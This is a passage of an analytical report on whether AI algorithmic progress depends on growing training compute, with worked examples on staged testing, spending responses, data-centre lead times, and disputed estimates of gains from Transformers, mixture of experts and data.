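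If small runs predict large-scale results poorly, the prediction version of the argument fails. The investment version can still hold because larger tests correct bad forecasts, but it requires money and enough chips to run those tests.

### Predicting large gains from small experiments

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defends the prediction version, as Davidson does. Criticising a study of past breakthroughs, he argued that what matters is whether mostly small experiments can find improvements that work at large scale, even if they do much less at small scale. If researchers measured how a method's gain changes with compute, they could have good reason to try it at large scale even if it did nothing for a small model or harmed it.

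One method in the earlier table has a gain that starts at 0.5x and reaches 5x at 10^23 FLOPs. Researchers could forecast the 5x gain by comparing the method with its baseline at 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 FLOPs and extending the trend. These runs would take about 2 × 10^20 FLOPs in total, or 0.2% of a single run at 10^23.

Such a forecast can be quite wrong and still lead to the right decision. If each tenfold increase above 10^20 FLOPs multiplied the gain by 1.4 instead of 1.6, the method would still reach 3.5x, and the developer would still want it. But if the trend reverses above 10^20, the forecast fails no matter how precisely the researchers measured the small runs.

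The prediction version of the argument needs only enough predictable gains to keep progress going, and some way to tell which gains those are. Greenblatt accepts that labs' secret methods may well be harder to predict than published ones.

Davidson calls the production function a "weakest link" formula because progress stalls if either input does. In his alternative, published by Forethought, AI has several possible routes to improvement and needs only one to work. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better experiments, build better software around an existing model, or use a model's output to train the next. In this model, a compute shortage prevents an explosion only if it blocks all of these routes. But the routes aren't independent. Better training data and software also need testing, often on a strong model, so a shortage of large experiments could slow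 several routes at once.

Davidson also credits Greenblatt with an extreme example, in which a laboratory with unlimited AI workers could have them do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads instead of running an experiment. Davidson says this would never be practical, and uses it only to show that labour can in principle replace compute completely. But AI workers also run on chips, and simulating an experiment this way would take far more compute than running it. The example therefore doesn't help a laboratory whose hardware is fixed.

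People who think early gains predict returns at larger scale can still think compute matters a great deal. In the production function with r = 0 and equal weights, cutting research compute to a fifth slows progress by a factor of 2.2. If AI systems do the research on the same chips, the cut also removes four-fifths of the workforce, and progress slows by a factor of between 2.2 and 5, depending on how much of the workers' effort was duplicated.

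### Using small tests to choose larger ones

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who is now an independent researcher, had an AI agent tune a small language model, then predicted in March 2026 that every leading laboratory would use swarms of agents in this way. He expected laboratories to "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales", with humans contributing optionally (Kahn, 2026, *The Karpathy Loop*). He acknowledged that the work is much more complex at scale but called it "just engineering". His prediction covers the testing half of the investment version and doesn't depend on early results bringing in outside money.

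The appeal of staged testing is easiest to see with invented figures. Suppose a developer has 1,000 ideas and three sizes of test.

| Stage | Ideas tested | Cost per test | Cost of stage | Ideas kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 | $10,000 | $10 million | 50 |
| Medium | 50 | $1 million | $50 million | 5 |
| Full size | 5 | $100 million | $500 million | those that work |

The bill is $560 million. Testing all 1,000 ideas at full size would cost $100 billion, about 180 times as much.

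No developer would pay $100 billion for this, so a fairer comparison is with what else $560 million could buy. That depends on how many of the ideas would work at full size. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 6 of the 1,000 would, that 4 of those pass the small test, and that 3 of those 4 also pass the medium one.

| Stage | Ideas tested that would work at full size | Chance that a tested idea works |
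|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 of 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Medium | 4 of 50 | 8% |
| Full size | 3 of 5 | 60% |

Staged testing finds three ideas that work. With the same money and no screening, the developer could test five or six ideas at full size and would most likely find none. The small test is a poor predictor, since 46 of the 50 ideas that pass it don't work at full size. But the investment version requires only that an early signal justify the next test. Passing the small test raises an idea's chance of success from 0.6% to 8%, which may be enough to justify spending $1 million on the next one.

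False positives, the ideas that pass a test but fail at full size, account for 44% of the total cost. Medium tests of the 46 false positives cost $46 million, and the two that pass cost another $200 million in the final stage. Because most of the waste comes from those two ideas, the medium test is the best place to spend more. Doubling its cost would add $50 million and would pay for itself if it kept one more false positive out of the final stage.

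A false positive comes to light at the next stage, but nobody retests a rejected idea, so the developer never learns that three ideas that failed an early test would have worked. Forethought's interviews with researchers suggest that such ideas do exist. The developer's records would still look excellent, with three successes in five full-size tests.

Checking for such losses is expensive. Giving the medium test to 50 randomly chosen ideas out of the 950 that failed the small one would cost $50 million and have only a 10% chance of including either of the two good ones. Testing all 950 would cost more than the whole programme. A cheaper remedy, taken from the prediction version, is to run each small test at two smaller sizes as well and promote ideas whose gains rise with size. If those runs cost a tenth and a hundredth as much as the small test, they add only $1.1 million. This would catch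 a method that starts at 0.5x and climbs steadily, but not one like reinforcement learning from human feedback if the small models were too weak to do the task at all.

Automated research mainly adds ideas at the cheap, small-test stage. With 10,000 ideas instead of 1,000, that stage costs $100 million and the total rises by only 16%, to $650 million. But the developer still runs just five full-size tests, so the extra 9,000 ideas help only if the small and medium tests rank them well enough that better ideas reach those five. On this point the investment version overlaps a good deal with the frontier view, since final proof still takes a large run. They differ on whether early results are a good guide to which ideas should get the few large tests, and whether those results can bring in the money for more of them.

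Each working idea in the example costs about $187 million to find. A 1.3x gain cuts the compute bill for a given model by 23%, so the idea pays for itself once the developer applies it to training that would otherwise cost about $810 million. Such a programme is therefore worth most to the developers with the largest training budgets. It may also make those budgets grow, depending on what developers do with the savings.

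### Why a better method can raise spending

Around the start of 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model trained with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. Many commentators concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips. Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that better methods usually lead companies to spend more on training.

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, uses the term "compute multiplier" for what this report calls a compute-equivalent gain. In his illustration, a $10 million model solves 40% of important coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. A 2x multiplier cuts those costs to $5 million and $50 million. He reports that leading companies often find multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and very occasionally 10x, and that they put the whole saving into smarter models, limited only by how much money they have.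 The gain in his illustration is scale-invariant, since it halves the cost of both models.

A simple model shows what this argument needs. Let S be spending on training and f the gain from a new method, so that the developer gets effective compute of f·S. If V is the value of the resulting model in dollars, the developer chooses S to maximise

V(f·S) − S

If value grows as effective compute raised to a power v between 0 and 1, the best level of spending is proportional to f^(v/(1−v)), which always rises with f. Other assumptions about value lead to different results.

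| How value depends on effective compute | Best spending after a 2x gain |
|---|---|
| Grows with its square root (v = 0.5) | 2x |
| Grows with its fifth root (v = 0.2) | 1.2x |
| Rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase | unchanged |
| Stops rising once the model reaches a target | 0.5x, if the developer was just reaching the target |

In Amodei's coding example, performance rises 20 percentage points with each tenfold increase in spending. If every point were worth the same, the third row would apply. A 2x multiplier would make the model about 6 points better, and the company would spend what it had planned to. For spending to rise, later points must be worth more than earlier ones. Amodei believes they are. He suggests that another factor of ten might separate an undergraduate's ability from a PhD's, and he thinks the value at the end of the curve is very high. He also runs a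 company that depends on investors sharing this belief.

In an essay published in early 2025, Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion by separating two effects. The performance effect is that a better method makes a large training run produce a better model, so the run is a better investment. The substitution effect is that cheaper AI leads customers to use it in place of other things, above all human labour. Total spending on AI depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and other goods (not the elasticity discussed earlier, which was between compute and labour inside a laboratory). Cheaper AI takes a larger share of the economy's spending if this elasticity is above 1, and a smaller share if it is below 1.

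The essay's main evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while methods were improving quickly. This shows that better methods don't always reduce total spending, but they may not have caused the rise, because chips were also improving and companies were competing to build larger models.

Both essays discuss methods that had already worked in a large model, and neither argues that a small experiment is enough to raise money. Epoch AI comes closest, suggesting that algorithmic improvements may be what lets laboratories achieve the breakthroughs that secure more funding. An investor looking at a small experiment has to believe both that the gain will transfer to a larger scale and that a better model will earn more. Whether investors have paid for larger runs on such evidence is a historical question.

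### When a better method would cut spending

Ordinary computing shows that the effect can reverse. Epoch AI cites estimates by the economist William Nordhaus that the cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of US output in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. After the dot-com crash the share fell, although computation kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that demand became saturated, because once most people own a phone, a second one is of little use to them.

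AI would follow the same path if its useful abilities stopped growing. If larger models were hardly better than today's and nearly everyone who wanted a chatbot already had one, a method that halved the compute needed to run it would mostly just halve spending on that compute. Developers who think AI can replace workers expect a much larger market. Labour receives about 60% of US output, and Epoch AI put spending on all computing hardware at about 0.6%, so there would be room for hardware spending to grow a hundredfold.

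The type of improvement also matters. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, mainly makes existing abilities cheaper and does little for the best models. A gain that shrinks with scale likewise lowers the price of small models but gives developers no reason to build a bigger one. The investment version of the argument therefore still depends on gains carrying over to larger scale, at least by the time the large test is over. If promising methods kept failing in large tests, investors would presumably stop paying for the tests.

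The popular comparison with energy is inconclusive. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, invoked the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption. Epoch AI points out that most studies of modern energy use find that efficiency reduces total consumption. Better fuel economy in cars has mostly just cut costs, while greater efficiency in water markets has often raised consumption.

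### How long money takes to become compute

Even when an early result brings in money, turning that money into chips takes time. The quickest way is to rent chips that already exist. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre. According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, this would provide over 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts within a month. Fortune (2026) reported that the centre dated from 2024 and that Grok, the AI assistant it was meant to train, hadn't used all its capacity. The deal moved existing compute between companies without adding to the world's total. Anthropic also said the capacity would go directly towards serving its subscribers, so the deal doesn't show how quickly a company could expand its research.

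Building new capacity takes much longer. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported that construction took between just over a year and about 3.6 years for the sites in one of Epoch AI's databases. Getting power can take longer than construction. Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center* gives an average US wait of four years for a grid connection, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. The fastest AI sites must have applied well before construction started or found power some other way.

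Frontier data centers also cost far more than any single experiment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that they cost $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. It forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site would be completed 18 months after its first phase opened, and that the first phase of Meta's Hyperion site would open in January 2028.

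This delay affects small and medium tests less. A laboratory can rent chips for them in many ordinary data centres, while a record-breaking training run needs a very large number of chips working together. Money can therefore speed up early testing well before it can increase the size of the final run.

The delay limits what the investment version of the argument can support. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) distinguishes a software feedback loop from a hardware one. The software loop runs on a fixed set of chips, while the hardware loop needs developers to buy more chips or engineers to design better ones. Raising money on an early result and spending it on compute is part of the hardware loop, so by definition it can't produce a software intelligence explosion, though it can speed up AI progress while hardware grows.

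The two loops could also run at very different speeds. In one of Forethought's illustrations, AI software takes a month to double in capability after full automation, and each later doubling takes 63% as long as the one before. Five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, then take about 73 days. A data centre ordered on the first day would still be under construction. In a slower illustration, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so five take about 300 days. New chips would matter much more in that case, because they would start to arrive as software progress was slowing down. Forethought notes that hardware probably won't stay fixed in practice, which makes some kind of intelligence explosion more likely than its software-only analysis implies.

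After a promising early result, a company with a fixed supply of chips can still run a larger test by taking chips from customers or from a weaker research project. It can do this in a day, but only until it has no more chips to move. If a tenth of its chips already go to research, it can increase its research compute at most tenfold in total.

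## How much past progress depended on growing compute

A company with no more chips to reallocate can still improve its methods. Forecasters usually use past progress to estimate how fast it could do so, but that progress happened while the compute used in notable training runs was growing about fourfold a year. If part of that progress came from existing methods giving larger gains as compute grew, that part would stop when compute stopped growing.

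To measure how much past progress depended on growing compute, Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000x algorithmic gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for language models up to 2023. They tested individual improvements in tiny models, compared how fast different designs improve with compute, and took other figures from the literature. The current version of their paper accounts for 3,360x. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that comes from two changes whose gains depend on how much compute is used. The paper's first version and the abstract published with the ICML conference in 2026 give a total of 6,930x instead.

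### Where the gains came from

In their ablations, Gundlach and colleagues replaced one modern component at a time with an older one in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters.

| Modern component | Approximate gain |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer) | 1.2x |
| Newer way of encoding word order | 1.4x |
| Normalising values before each layer instead of after it | 1.9x |
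| Simpler normalisation formula | 1.1x |
| Newer schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05x |
| Adam-type optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.9x |

These gains overlap. Multiplying the individual gains between an LSTM and the modern Transformer gives 21.7x, but the measured gain for the whole change was 7.9x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Components developed to work together do badly when one of them is replaced, so testing them one by one exaggerates what each contributed. The size of the overlap is less certain. In the first version of the paper, individual training curves give a combined gain of 2.7x for the four components the researchers reverted together, while the fitted lines give 1.33x.

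Either way, the gains at this scale are far too small to explain 22,000x. The combined gain is about 76x, which is 7.9x multiplied by the paper's estimates from the literature for mixture of experts (2x), better datasets (3x) and better tokenisers (1.6x), which split text into word fragments.

Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 11.2 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate at several sizes. The Transformers' loss fell faster as compute increased, so their advantage grew from 7.9x to 29x within the tested range. The researchers then extrapolated both trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, their figure for the 2023 compute frontier.

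| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's rule | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

The three rows are based on different kinds of evidence. The 352x is an extrapolation from experiments. The 3.7x comes from a formula for how much compute Kaplan's rule would have wasted, assuming Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law is true. The 2.6x is roughly the measured 1.33x multiplied by an assumed 2x for mixture of experts.

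The second row is an odd kind of progress because it corrects a mistake that researchers made by extrapolating from small models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests that the correction took until 2022 because the mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and because finding it took a series of expensive runs. On this account, researchers found the problem fairly soon after it started to matter.

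### How far the experiments reach

Ho, who led the 22,000x estimate, wrote in Epoch AI's essay that the results support the idea of scale dependence but aren't a "slam-dunk argument". The experiments used 10^13 to 10^18 FLOPs, and those with LSTMs used less than 10^17. Ho calls extrapolating the results to 10^23 FLOPs heroic.

The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. A gain of 3,360x at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs implies that an LSTM would need about 4 × 10^25 FLOPs to match the modern methods. That is more than eight orders of magnitude more compute than any LSTM in the experiments used, and nobody is likely to train one that large to check the estimate.

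A small error in an exponent greatly changes the estimated gain over such a wide range of compute. With the fitted exponents, 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. Over six orders of magnitude, the gain grows about 210-fold. It would grow only 56-fold if the LSTM's true exponent were 0.072, and 1,000-fold if that exponent were 0.062. Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity analysis gives totals from 485x to 35,860x in its narrower case and from 17x to 2.16 million x in its wider one.

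The LSTM's exponent is also the one most likely to be wrong, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues used a single-layer LSTM at every size because that worked best in the range they tested. They also switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, although the best LSTM recipes of the time used it. Switching it off lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Using the paper's estimate of the irreducible loss and its fitted exponent, that drop is equivalent to about eight times the compute, as much as the entire measured gain from LSTM to Transformer at the smallest sizes. Another setting of similar importance, especially one that matters more in larger models, could remove much of the 352x.

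Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this risk and give a precedent. Researchers long believed that plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found that the right settings nearly closed the gap.

Other comparisons of the two designs disagree. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models in which Transformers also had the steeper scaling line, and a 2022 study of machine translation that found little difference between Transformers and LSTM hybrids. Sanderson and colleagues had put the Transformer's gain at 20x to 50x at around 10^19 FLOPs, so a large advantage well above the scale of these experiments is plausible, though there is no comparable check at 10^22 FLOPs.

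The claim that later improvements don't depend on scale is also weaker than it looks. The scaling exponent was 0.093 with the four newer components and 0.089 without them. That gap is small but larger than the reported error, and over six orders of magnitude of compute it would multiply the gain by about 1.9, from 1.33x to 2.5x. Gundlach and colleagues also tested the four components' effect on the exponent only together, so one that helps more at scale could have cancelled one that helps less. Their models processed just 128 tokens at a time, so the experiments couldn't capture the benefits of methods that help with long texts.

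These weaknesses make it hard to use the paper to support the frontier view. The 352x figure is a forecast of large-scale returns from very small experiments, so accepting it means accepting that runs below 10^18 FLOPs can reveal a method's value at 10^22. This is what the prediction version of the early-signal view claims. Rejecting such forecasts removes most of the evidence that past progress depended on growing compute.

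### Why progress depends on the baseline

A laboratory that only buys more chips can appear to be improving its methods, as the earlier comparison with LSTMs and plain Transformers showed. The paper's formulas show how much this depends on the baseline. Suppose the laboratory trains one modern Transformer with 10^19 FLOPs and later another with 10^22, without changing any methods.

| Baseline | Apparent improvement in method |
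|---|---|
| LSTM | about 15x |
| Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | about 3.4x |
| The same modern Transformer | none |

The figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The 15x figure measures how much worse off the laboratory would be if it had kept the LSTM, and this loss does grow with scale. But forecasting what new research will add requires a baseline close to current methods, because a long record of rapid gains over the LSTM is compatible with no further gains over today's models.

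The choice of end point has a similar effect. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction uses a trend line through notable models as its frontier, and that line reaches only about 10^23 FLOPs by 2025. The largest current runs use around 1,000 times more. Extending the comparison to that scale would multiply the Transformer's gain over the LSTM by another 15, without any new invention.

It is less clear that this effect inflated the original 22,000x. A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that Ho and colleagues' post-2018 data include models of many sizes from many dates, so if later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, fitting a statistical model to the data should show no progress. That's right in principle, but newer models were usually also larger, so the data can't separate time from compute very well, and the commenter agreed that this makes the results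 noisy. Ho now thinks that much of the measured gain probably came from scaling up a few methods.

### The dispute over mixture of experts

In the reconstruction, Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture of experts as a constant 2x gain. They didn't test it themselves, because such models are hard to train at small sizes. They took the number from several studies, most of which found a gain of about 2x or less, and left how the gain behaves at larger scale to future work.

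Two studies designed to measure how the gain scales give much higher figures. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and fitted a formula for the gain over a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The gain is larger for models that use a smaller share of their experts, the separate blocks a model chooses between, and it also rises with compute. For a model that uses 3.1% of its experts at a time, the formula implies that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.26.

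In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024), Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues ran over 100 experiments with models of up to 3.7 billion parameters. They found that splitting the experts into smaller ones made mixture-of-experts models more efficient, and they estimated larger gains than Tian and colleagues did.

| Source | 10^18 FLOPs | 10^20 | 10^22 | 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
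| Gundlach and colleagues (assumed) | 2x | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| Tian and colleagues (from their formula) | 2.9x | 4.6x | 7.2x | 15x |
| Krajewski and colleagues | not given | 20x | not given | over 40x |

Tian and colleagues' estimate has better support because they tested it well above the scale of the runs it was based on, which used up to about 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. They trained a 17.5-billion-parameter model that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token, and a dense 6.1-billion-parameter model, on the same trillion tokens. The first model used about a seventh of the compute and reached a slightly lower loss. Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated far beyond their experiments to get their figure of 40x. Both groups find that the gain grows, but their estimates already differ by a factor of four at 10^20 FLOPs, so its size is still very uncertain.

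Krajewski and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the advantage of mixture of experts over dense models narrowed with scale, and another earlier study that predicted dense models would overtake it. They attribute these findings to holding the amount of training and the size of each expert fixed. When they let both vary, the advantage grew with scale. The earlier measurements may have been accurate for a version of the method that nobody had yet tuned for larger scale.

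The estimated gain from mixture of experts also depends on what the comparison holds constant. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain for a fixed number of experts, which leaves out the benefit of adding more. One of their sources, *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025), compares it with a dense model that has the same total number of parameters, compute and data. Mixture of experts still performed better, but matching total parameters removes much of its usual advantage, which is having many parameters while using few of them at once.

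Theory doesn't settle the dispute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and not its exponents, which would keep the gain flat as scale increases. Saving FLOPs also doesn't always save money. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) finds that using fewer experts at a time lowers the achievable loss at every compute budget, but that the best design by FLOPs isn't the best one for a real cluster of chips.

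Using 7.2x instead of a flat 2x for 2023 would raise the reconstructed total from 3,360x to about 12,000x, and the share from scale-dependent changes from 88% to 97%. With 20x, the total would be over 33,000x, more than the 22,000x it is meant to explain. But models built by 2023 mostly used large experts, and designs with many small ones spread later. So 2x may be reasonable for the period Gundlach and colleagues cover but much too low for current models.

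### What better data contributed

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, because models' losses on different texts aren't comparable. Patel and Han avoided this problem in September 2026 by scoring models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They combined seven model recipes with seven public datasets, using one recipe and one dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained the combinations with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs.

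Patel and Han's figures at 10^19 FLOPs, 12.0x for newer data and 3.7x for newer recipes, would multiply to 44x. But moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 gave a joint gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. Patel and Han describe the two improvements as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. Measured in compute, however, the joint gain is only about a third of the product of the separate gains. The gains from the components in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations overlapped similarly.

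All of this progress happened at fixed compute, so it would not have stopped if training runs had stopped growing. Most of it came from a source that Gundlach and colleagues left out. The modest 3.7x gain from recipes also fits their finding that improvements since the original Transformer add little in small models.

Patel and Han warn that both figures may change with scale, probably in opposite directions. Small models have little capacity and benefit a lot from carefully chosen text, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Heavy filtering can even become harmful, because it leaves so little text that the model has to train on it repeatedly. Many changes to the recipes were meant to stop large runs from failing or to reduce the compute needed for longer texts, and these benefits can't be measured in a small run. At the frontier, data might therefore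 account for less than 12.0x and recipes for more than 3.7x.

The measurements are noisy as well. The GPT-NeoX recipe beat GPT-2's at most of the smaller scales but scored worse at 10^19 FLOPs, even though its pretraining loss was still lower. Patel and Han think this may be noise in the tests. They also expect the true uncertainty about recipes to be greater than their error bars, since they tuned little besides the learning rate.

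Byrnes reached a similar split in a different way. In early 2026, Karpathy trained a model as good as GPT-2 for $73, about 1/600 of what the original cost in 2019. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for 6x of the reduction, better learning algorithms for 5x, better use of the chips for 2.5x and better data for 8x. He chose these numbers to fit the total, so they are only one possible breakdown.

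Recent progress is hard to explain by scale-dependent methods alone. Ho notes that models improved over the year before his February 2026 essay without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily. Much of the improvement came from post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. The most important recent form of post-training is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the early gain from models trained this way, called reasoning models, was equivalent to using about 10 times as much pretraining compute. That gain falls outside the period they study.

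Forethought thinks this kind of training probably depends on scale, because a model has to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes, but says nobody has conclusive evidence. No published study reports how the gain from post-training varies with compute, so the 88% applies only to pretraining loss, not to AI progress as a whole.

### If compute stopped growing

In its notes on scale-dependent algorithms, Forethought draws two opposite conclusions from this history, one of which is that progress at fixed compute is slower than people thought. It compares a 21,400x efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 as frontier compute grew, a doubling about every 7 months, with a 155x gain at a constant 10^18 FLOPs, a doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155x comes from the switch to the Transformer, so the rate since then would be much slower.

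The 21,400x figure and Forethought's 91x for the Transformer's advantage in 2017 need updating, because both come from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. If the total for 2025 fell in the same proportion as the one for 2023, the doubling time along the frontier would rise by only about half a month. The 155x figure for fixed compute is less secure, since it doesn't appear in the text of either version, and the first version gives only about 20x for ten years of progress at 10^18 FLOPs.

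Past progress may also be a poor guide to what researchers could find at fixed compute. Forethought pictures improvements in separate pools, each available only once training runs are large enough for its methods to help. Researchers can therefore infer little about the size of the next pool from the size of earlier ones. If a software intelligence explosion began after runs had reached 10^32 FLOPs, there might be many methods to find that do nothing at 10^27.

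The first conclusion deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, however shaky, while the second is mainly that those measurements may not apply. An unexplored pool could be small as well as large, so the second conclusion by itself should widen a forecast in both directions without raising its central estimate. Forethought does give a reason to expect large pools. It argues that more compute probably leaves more room for different methods, much as there is more to gain from organizing 10,000 people well than from organizing ten.

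Laboratories have also had the least time to explore the scales they reached most recently, so more methods may remain to be found there. But if those methods help only at that scale, finding them requires experiments at that scale, and a company with fixed compute can't run more of these by adding automated researchers. The methods would speed up automated research most if they had a detectable effect in smaller runs, such as a gain that starts below 1x and rises steadily with scale.

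One proposed international agreement to limit AI development would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOPs and restrict research on algorithms, partly because the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. Forethought argues that if most of this fall depended on growing compute, a cap would stay effective for longer than its designers assumed, and restricting research would be less necessary. It is more sceptical of plans that let training runs grow while trying to slow algorithmic progress, because scale-dependent methods become easier to notice as compute rises. For example, even a badly built Transformer would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin.

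## Whether past breakthroughs showed up in small experiments

Transformers clearly outperform LSTMs at today's scale, but researchers comparing the two in 2017 had only small models. If the best past methods had looked useless in small models, a laboratory limited to small experiments would probably miss the next ones too.

*LLM-e Guess* (Foley, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied how the gains from seven well-known methods depend on compute. Sanderson and Josephson were on the team, and this is the study of past breakthroughs that Greenblatt criticised. Josephson concluded from it that the largest advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate. He estimated that these advances made up perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

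### What the study tested

The team called a method compute-dependent if it helps little or not at all at low compute but a lot at high compute, and compute-independent if it gives similar gains at both. They estimated each method's gain from published results.

| Method | Estimated gain | Team's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10x to 50x | dependent |
| Mixture of experts | 7x to 11x | dependent |
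| Sparse attention (each token draws on only part of the earlier text) | 4.8x | dependent |
| Multi-query attention (a way to store less data while generating text) | 1x in training, 12x in generating text | dependent |
| FlashAttention | 2x to 4x | independent |
| Rotary encoding of word order | 1.7x | independent |
| Layer normalisation | 1.7x | independent |

Josephson calculates the 99% share by multiplying gains together. On a logarithmic scale, the scale-dependent methods account for about 77% of the training gains in the table, close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale-dependent changes. But each figure in the table comes from one or two comparisons at published scales, and a large gain at one scale doesn't show that the gain was small at a lower one.

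To check the classification, the team trained a scaled-down GPT-2 with and without several of the methods. Josephson gives its size as 165 million parameters, but the layer sizes in the paper imply about 50 million. Each run processed 13 billion tokens, which took roughly 4 × 10^18 FLOPs. Layer normalisation gave a gain of 2.2x to 2.4x and rotary encoding 1.4x to 1.5x. Together with FlashAttention, they gave 3.0x to 3.1x.

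The paper's abstract gives the combined gain as up to 3.5x. The difference probably comes from how the team counted FLOPs. They multiplied training steps by how busy the chips were, so FlashAttention, which keeps chips busier, appeared to need more operations, and its measured gain fell below 1x. Counting steps alone gives a combined gain of about 3.5x. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of that gain comes from layer normalisation, a 2016 method that the baseline model lacked.

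The team tested only one method from the dependent group, multi-query attention, and it left the loss unchanged. They left out mixture of experts because their model was too small, and sparse attention because they couldn't get a reliable version running, though a rough attempt scored about 0.5x. They also trained at only one model size. The experiments show that some independent methods help a small model, but provide almost no evidence about whether the big advances needed scale.

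### Where the big advances first appeared

Greenblatt made this criticism in the comments on Josephson's essay and added that the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention all first appeared in papers whose final runs used around 10^19 FLOPs, seven orders of magnitude below current frontier runs. He thinks the researchers probably found each idea with 5 to 100 times less compute and used the final runs to confirm it.

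The Transformer's origins support him. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) reports training the larger of its two main models for 3.5 days on eight chips. In English-to-German translation, that model beat the best earlier systems by more than 2 points on BLEU, a score of how closely a translation matches human ones. The smaller model also beat every earlier system, with a fraction of the training compute. Foley and colleagues' 50x estimate, their highest for any method they call compute-dependent, comes from the same paper. The larger model took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOPs and performed about as well as an older system that had taken 1.2 × 10^21. Researchers measured this gain in a run that would now count as tiny.

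The team also wrote that the Transformer's advantages emerge only in much larger models, citing a study of speech models. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared language models, the Transformer was already several times more efficient than the LSTM at the smallest sizes.

Mixture of experts is a less clear case. The 2017 version placed its experts after an LSTM layer. The Switch Transformer of 2021, which put them inside a Transformer, trained about 7x faster than an ordinary Transformer. Foley and colleagues note that even the smallest Switch experiments used about 1,000 times more compute per token than the 2017 ones, yet both found similar benefits. They concede that the method is "not extremely compute-dependent". Their upper estimate of the gain, 11x, comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, which also differed in their data, chips and other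 methods. To use mixture of experts in very large models, developers also had to spread work evenly between experts and move data between chips efficiently, and neither problem is very visible in a small run.

The disagreement over multi-query attention is partly about the method's purpose, which was to speed up text generation rather than lower the loss. A model generating text stores data about every earlier token, with a separate set for each of its attention heads, the parallel units that retrieve information from earlier text. Multi-query attention makes the heads share one set, so a model with 64 heads stores a sixty-fourth as much. In the original 2019 tests, the time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds and translation quality hardly changed. The benefit was therefore visible in a small model, and Greenblatt points out that anyone could have calculated the memory saving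 for a large one without training it. He suspects that few people cared about generation speed at the time.

| Method | Largest run when introduced (FLOPs) | Benefit visible at the time | Early large-scale use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, January 2017 | about 10^19 (Greenblatt's figure) | more parameters for the same compute per token | Switch Transformer, 2021; DeepSeek-V3, 2024 |
| Transformer, June 2017 | 2.3 × 10^19 | better translations for up to 50x less compute | GPT-3, 2020 |
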